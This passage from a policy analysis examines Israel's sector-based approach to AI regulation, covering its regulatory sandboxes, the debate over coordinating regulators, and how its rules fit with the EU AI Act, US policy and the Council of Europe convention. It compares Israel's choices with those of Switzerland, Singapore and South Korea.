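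Israel's government created a National AI Directorate in October 2025, about a year after the comptroller criticised the lack of a lead body, and approved a new AI programme in June 2026. Israel held another election in 2026, so the fate of the previous programme is a reason to be cautious about both.

### Israel's sandboxes

Regulatory sandboxes have the longest record of any part of Israel's approach, and they show how much legal change a flexible policy can require. Cahane and Sierra (2025), in *Nascent regulatory sandbox frameworks for AI in Israel*, trace the most developed sandbox, for driverless vehicles, to a cabinet resolution of January 2017. Early trials conflicted with a rule that drivers must keep control of the steering wheel. Another rule allowed only vehicles meeting international standards to be registered, and no such standards existed for driverless vehicles. The government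 amended the regulations to allow exemptions, but statutes still posed obstacles, including a requirement for a human driver in the vehicle.

Parliament removed the remaining obstacles in 2022 by amending the Traffic Ordinance, which now lets officials waive or adapt rules for a trial. Only companies registered in Israel can apply for a permit, which lasts three years and can be extended to a total of nine. The company must report safety incidents and run a staffed control centre that can intervene in the vehicle's operation. Officials can suspend or revoke the permit after a serious incident. The northern city of Nahariya became the first with an autonomous bus on a regular public route.

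This is a real success, but companies got their flexibility from a detailed statute that came before the 2023 policy and has little to do with soft law.

Efforts to create a sandbox for financial technology have gone less well. A finance ministry team recommended one in 2019, and the government published a bill in January 2021, but Cahane and Sierra still described it as a proposal in December 2025. The bill would have a committee of five agencies select companies, with the consent of the regulator responsible for each. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can run a sandbox alone. The Israeli committee might reduce gaps between agencies, but rivalries between them could also affect its work. The bill doesn't make clear how a company would move from temporary relief to a permanent licence. In its interim report, the team on AI in finance warned that the committee might be cumbersome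 and suggested that financial regulators set up their own sandboxes. It also noted that the contribution of sandboxes to financial innovation worldwide remained unclear.

In January 2025 the justice ministry published guidelines for any regulator that wants to design a sandbox, and the Regulatory Authority published a shorter version. A regulator should first identify the rules that block a new technology, because reinterpreting an existing rule may be enough. If it isn't, the regulator selects participants, sets conditions, monitors the trial and then decides whether to extend it, license the product, end the experiment or change the rules.

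The guidelines also say that the power to exempt a company from a rule must have the same legal rank as the rule. A regulator can therefore suspend a statutory requirement only if a statute authorises it to, and the ministry supplied model wording for such statutes. Britain's bill would give sandboxes their own legal basis, whereas Israel has so far provided drafting advice. Cahane and Sierra add that sector-specific sandboxes may do little about problems common to all sectors, such as accountability for algorithms and human oversight.

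### Can a centre without powers align regulators?

In their *Response of the Tachlith Institute and the Federmann Center* to the 2022 draft, two Israeli research bodies called the policy an eclectic menu of tools from which each regulator would choose differently. They doubted that a coordination centre that could only advise would make the regulators consistent. They expected some uses of AI to face overlapping rules and others none, with general-purpose systems the most likely to be left uncovered. They also warned that courts and agencies might interpret the same parts of tort or discrimination law differently across sectors.

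They proposed a "regulator of regulators" that could set binding policy for uses of AI that cross sectors, tell other regulators how to interpret the law and reconsider their decisions on appeal. They modelled it on a 2018 draft law on cyber defence, and preferred it to a horizontal law, which they thought would cost local industry too much. They also wanted every regulator to follow the same method. For a diagnostic machine in a clinic, for example, officials would ask whether existing rules cover it, whether applying those rules would serve their purpose, and whether the health ministry or another agency has the authority and expertise to decide.

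The record up to 2024 cannot settle whether a coordinator without powers is enough, because Israel's coordinating centre hardly existed. The finance team is evidence against the strongest version of the criticism, since its six member bodies agreed on a common approach to AI although no one could order them to. But they share an industry and had worked together before, and no similar team had to reach agreement across sectors such as banking, health and transport. The critics look right about general-purpose systems, as do Roberts and colleagues about Britain.

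The fintech bill suggests that their remedy also has drawbacks. A body with formal powers over several regulators can be slow, and the regulators may resist it. Binding powers alone also would not solve the more basic problem that a change of leadership can disrupt the work. In Israel a change of government stalled the national programme, and in Britain a new prime minister broke up the department behind the white paper. A coordinator needs a budget and a secure place in government before the extent of its powers matters much. A statute could help provide both, even if it gave the coordinator no authority over other regulators.

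Barda, Shaked and Murtazashvili (2026) classify Israel's approach as a coordinated form of soft law, which fairly describes the policy as written. In practice, most of the documented coordination took place within finance, and the rules with the clearest effects, the banking supervisor's directive and the traffic statute, are legally binding. Israel's system has so far worked best where a regulator already had strong powers or parliament gave it new ones.

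## Compatibility with the EU and the US, and the choices of small exporting states

### Whose rules should Israel match?

The interoperability principle of Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology refers only to "leading countries and international organizations", but the ministry's 2022 Hebrew draft gives the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore as examples of leading countries. It lists the EU among the organisations, along with the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights body separate from the EU. It also mentions two bodies that write technical standards, the international organisation ISO and the US government agency NIST.

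The draft described shared technical standards as one way to keep Israeli rules close to foreign ones. How much this helps an exporter depends on what foreign authorities and customers will accept.

Interoperability can mean much less than market access. In 2023 the Policy Network on AI, part of a UN forum on internet governance, defined it as a mix of tools for guiding AI, contacts among interested parties and agreed ways to communicate, according to a paper for T20 Brasil, a group of think tanks advising the G20. A country could have all three while its companies still had to pass every foreign test from scratch. It matters to an exporter whether two countries share principles, share technical standards, or legally recognise each other's checks. Israel shares the principles and some of the standards, but has no agreement with the EU or the US that recognises its checks on AI.

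### Shared principles and the Council of Europe convention

Besides endorsing the OECD's principles, Israel was one of 11 non-member states that took part in drafting the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Israel signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the same day as the EU, the United States and Britain, but has not ratified it, according to the party list in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

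The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026. The Dutch list shows only the EU as having ratified. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three.

If Israel ratified the convention, its public sector would be affected most. Each party must apply the convention's obligations to public authorities, but can choose how to deal with companies. The EU has declared that it will apply the obligations to companies through the AI Act. Norway will also apply them to companies, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". Israel could choose the same option as Ukraine and keep its own sectoral approach to business, but it would still need rules for government AI, which the 2023 policy left out.

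Eunews reported that when the convention opened for signature, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, wrote, "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global". This exaggerates the connection, because the convention lacks the Act's list of high-risk products, conformity assessment and CE mark. Ratifying it would show that Israel shares the EU's stated values, but would not reduce the work an Israeli company must do to sell its product in Europe.

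### What technical standards can do

Standards are useful to exporters because customers can write them into contracts. The best known are ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. An Israeli company can adopt both without government action. Regulators can also borrow foreign methods. Israel's banking supervisor, for example, based its binding model-risk directive on American guidance.

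In the EU, however, a company is presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements only if it follows European standards that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create that presumption. The certificate also concerns the organisation, while the Act's requirements mostly concern the product. The Israeli credit-scoring firm could have an excellent procedure for checking its data and still have too little data on Polish borrowers.

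### Could the EU recognise Israel's AI rules?

Data protection offers an attractive precedent. The EU issued an adequacy decision for Israel in 2011 and confirmed it in January 2024, so European companies can send personal data to Israel without arranging special safeguards for each transfer. The decision covers the whole country, which helps every Israeli company that handles European data. Israel has had to change its laws to protect this status. In 2023 it adopted regulations giving people additional rights over data sent from Europe, and in 2024 parliament passed a major reform of the privacy law.

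In their response to the 2022 draft, the Tachlith Institute and Federmann Center warned that Israeli AI rules could fall behind Europe's, as Israel's privacy law had. They also argued that companies from well-prepared countries would find it easier to enter the European market.

The AI Act, however, has no equivalent of an adequacy decision. Even if Israel copied the Act word for word, the credit-scoring firm would still need its technical file, EU declaration of conformity, representative and registration. The EU would judge the firm's product and has no procedure for taking Israel's law into account.

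The EU AI Act comes closest to recognizing another country's rules in Article 39, which covers assessment bodies outside the EU. These bodies may do the work of European assessors if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet the same requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to seek such agreements. The bodies would still check products against EU requirements, so an agreement would give Israel recognition for its assessors but not for its rules.

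Israel and the EU have had a protocol on industrial products in force since 2013. They can extend it to new sectors where Israel has aligned its law with the EU's, but so far it covers only medicines. Adding AI would therefore require new Israeli legislation and the EU's consent.

Such an agreement would not help the credit-scoring firm, which assesses its own model. It could help makers of medical devices that use AI, and some makers of biometric systems, because they need an outside assessor and could then hire one in Israel. The agreement would also depend on politics. In September 2025 the Commission proposed suspending trade concessions to Israel over the war in Gaza, and Israel can't count on a new recognition agreement during such a dispute.

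### How American and European policy moved

When Israel published its policy, US federal oversight of AI was growing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and directed agencies to prepare guidance for their own fields. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered officials to remove policies that stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

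The change also reached technical guidance. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome state laws and leave AI to existing regulators, without creating a new agency. Israel chose a similar structure in 2023, although its policy puts more emphasis on ethical principles.

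Besides federal AI policy, an exporter to the United States faces state laws, which an executive order cannot repeal, and older federal statutes. California has had a law on the most advanced models since January 2026. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant specific reasons, whether or not it used AI. An American bank will therefore want the Israeli firm's model to produce reasons the bank can give applicants. For this product, the lending law has mattered more than the reversal of federal AI policy.

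The EU also moved towards lighter regulation, but not as far. The Commission dropped a proposed AI liability law in 2025, and the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in 2026. The rules for general-purpose models still became enforceable on schedule in August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

These changes support Israel's decision to wait. If Israel had copied the EU's timetable in 2024, it would have had to amend its law two years later, and a law based on Biden's order would have lost its model even sooner. Companies had less reason to wait, because the EU changed its dates much more than its requirements for high-risk systems. An exporter that began testing its data for bias in 2024 will still need that work in 2027.

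### Paris, chips and Pax Silica

Israel's diplomacy has recently been closer to Washington than to Brussels. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and the EU endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Israel did not sign either. Its reasons can't be inferred from this alone, and in 2023 it had joined the EU, the US and Britain in the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. The Paris statement was not binding, so not signing it had no direct effect on exporters.

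Access to American chips mattered more in practice. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put Israel in a restricted category under a new export rule for AI processors. A month later, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the Trump administration planned to remove the restriction. Sources expected Washington to demand that Israel adopt rules to stop technology leaking to China, according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*. The US Commerce Department later confirmed that it would rescind and replace the whole rule, according to CTech's *Trump's AI chip policy shift poised to benefit Israel's tech sector*.

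In December 2025 Israel joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain also joined. For Israel, compatibility with the United States now partly means being trusted to receive advanced technology. This is a matter of export controls and security, in which bank and hospital regulators have little role. Joining the initiative doesn't conflict with the AI Act, so Israel can take part in American supply chains while its companies follow European product rules.

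### Switzerland, Singapore and South Korea

Switzerland also depends on exports and lies outside the EU, but it does a far larger share of its trade with the EU than Israel does. On 12 February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the Council of Europe convention and change Swiss law where the convention requires it. It wanted sector-specific changes where possible, and general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. It asked officials to prepare a draft law for consultation and a plan for non-binding measures by the end of 2026. Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025. Like Israel, it decided not to copy the AI Act, but it chose to use a treaty to decide which binding rules it needs.

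Switzerland's experience also shows that legal recognition can be fragile. An agreement used to let Swiss medical device makers sell in the EU on nearly the same terms as EU companies. In May 2021, after Switzerland ended talks on a broader treaty, the EU did not update the agreement for its new medical device law. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint EU representatives and relabel devices that had not changed.

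Singapore has relied on voluntary tools and on making them compatible with other countries' tools. Its government published a model framework for AI governance in 2019 and launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software, in 2022. Companies use it to test their systems against principles such as fairness and explainability, and can show the results to customers. In October 2023 Singapore's media and technology regulator and NIST published a joint mapping of AI Verify to the American risk framework, so a company using one can see which parts of the other it has covered. The mapping saves companies work, but it doesn't oblige an American or European authority to accept a Singaporean test. Singapore's financial regulator went beyond these tools in November 2025 by proposing guidelines on how banks and other financial firms should manage AI risks. Israel's 2023 policy called for a common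 risk management tool of its own, and Singapore's experience suggests building it around foreign frameworks from the start.

South Korea is a larger exporter with a bigger home market, and it chose a horizontal law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines support for industry with duties for "high-impact" uses, including loan screening. It also covers foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market, but only large ones must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose any for at least the first year. The Israeli firm would face familiar requirements there, such as risk management, explanations and human oversight, but far smaller penalties than in the EU.

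| | Horizontal AI law | Council of Europe convention | Paris statement, 2025 | EU adequacy decision for data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | No | Signed | Not signed | Yes |
| Switzerland | No | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Singapore | No | Not signed | Signed | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Not signed | Signed | Yes |

Four countries are too few to show which approach leads to more exports. They differ in size, products and dependence on Europe, and South Korea's law is less than a year old. The EU's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so no exporter has seen the full difference a domestic law makes to its preparation. The cases do show that a small exporting state has several workable options. South Korea's horizontal law doesn't give its companies automatic access to Europe, because they must still meet the AI Act's requirements.

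### Would a stronger system at home help exporters?

High-tech makes up half of Israel's exports, and exporters have to meet their customers' rules whatever Israel does. In the IAPP's analysis, a rigid Israeli law could diverge from foreign laws and leave companies complying with both. The IAPP expected Israeli companies to adopt responsible practices mainly because of contracts with foreign customers, and only marginally because of the government's policy. For example, a French lender will demand evidence about the credit-scoring firm's model because the lender has legal duties of its own.

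But Israelis benefit only incidentally from what foreign customers require. Israeli borrowers may benefit from European tests if a company sells the same model in France and Israel, but if it sells only in Israel, they depend on Israeli regulators. The IAPP doubted that all of these regulators had the skills to write AI guidance or would enforce it without specific legal powers. An Israeli law would not have to duplicate foreign work, because Israel could accept a company's EU documentation as proof that it meets a similar Israeli requirement. The ministry's draft cites a comparable change in 2021, when Israel brought its import rules closer to foreign ones to increase competition and lower prices.

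The Tachlith Institute and the Federmann Center thought firmer central direction would help exporters, even without an economy-wide law. The national regulator they proposed could follow changes in European law and prepare the whole market for them. This would matter most to start-ups, which in their view often make no voluntary commitment to human rights and so have more to learn when a European customer asks for evidence.

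Without an adequacy decision for AI, the benefit of a national regulator would be smaller than the comparison with data protection implies. The regulator could publish templates that match the EU's technical file, explain which standards count and help companies find suitable test data. This would save small companies money, but an advisory centre with enough staff could do the same without power over other regulators. The main argument for binding powers is therefore consistency within Israel.

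The Israel Tech Policy Institute thought soft law could work during a period of rapid change, but not in the long term. It expected leading economies to adopt formal legislation and wanted Israel to follow with a law that supported research while protecting people. Since then, South Korea has passed an AI law, the EU has delayed much of its AI Act, Britain still has no AI bill, and the US federal government has turned against new regulation. If Israel legislated now, it would no longer be following a clear international trend.

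The institute's concern about legal protection does not depend on that trend. The Tachlith and Federmann response used social media to show the harm that delaying regulation can do. American law gave platforms broad immunity for what users post, and the platforms then built automated filters that now shape what billions of people can say and see. States such as Texas have tried to restrict that power, but only after it became entrenched. The two bodies therefore wanted binding accountability for AI that has an immediate and significant effect on human rights, or that does damage later regulation would struggle to repair. This would be narrower than the EU's law, and Israel could adopt it sector by sector.

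Another criticism is that flexible regulation cannot replace a national strategy. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), a draft for industry comment, warned that Israel's position could erode without a strategy suited to AI. A research paper for the Knesset, Israel's parliament, reports a similar view that the national programme is too limited to make Israel a leading player. People who hold this view point to cybersecurity, where Israel became strong by spotting the opportunity early and concentrating its efforts.

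This criticism is mostly about investment, and an AI law would not supply computing power or researchers. But it also bears on compatibility, because the 2023 policy asks Israel to take an active part in writing international rules and standards, which requires experts who attend the meetings year after year. A small state can't make the EU or the United States adopt its rules, but it can influence a technical standard while others are still drafting it. Israel has some experience of international drafting from its work on the Council of Europe convention. Taking part in standards committees would benefit its exporters more directly, because their customers will use the standards.
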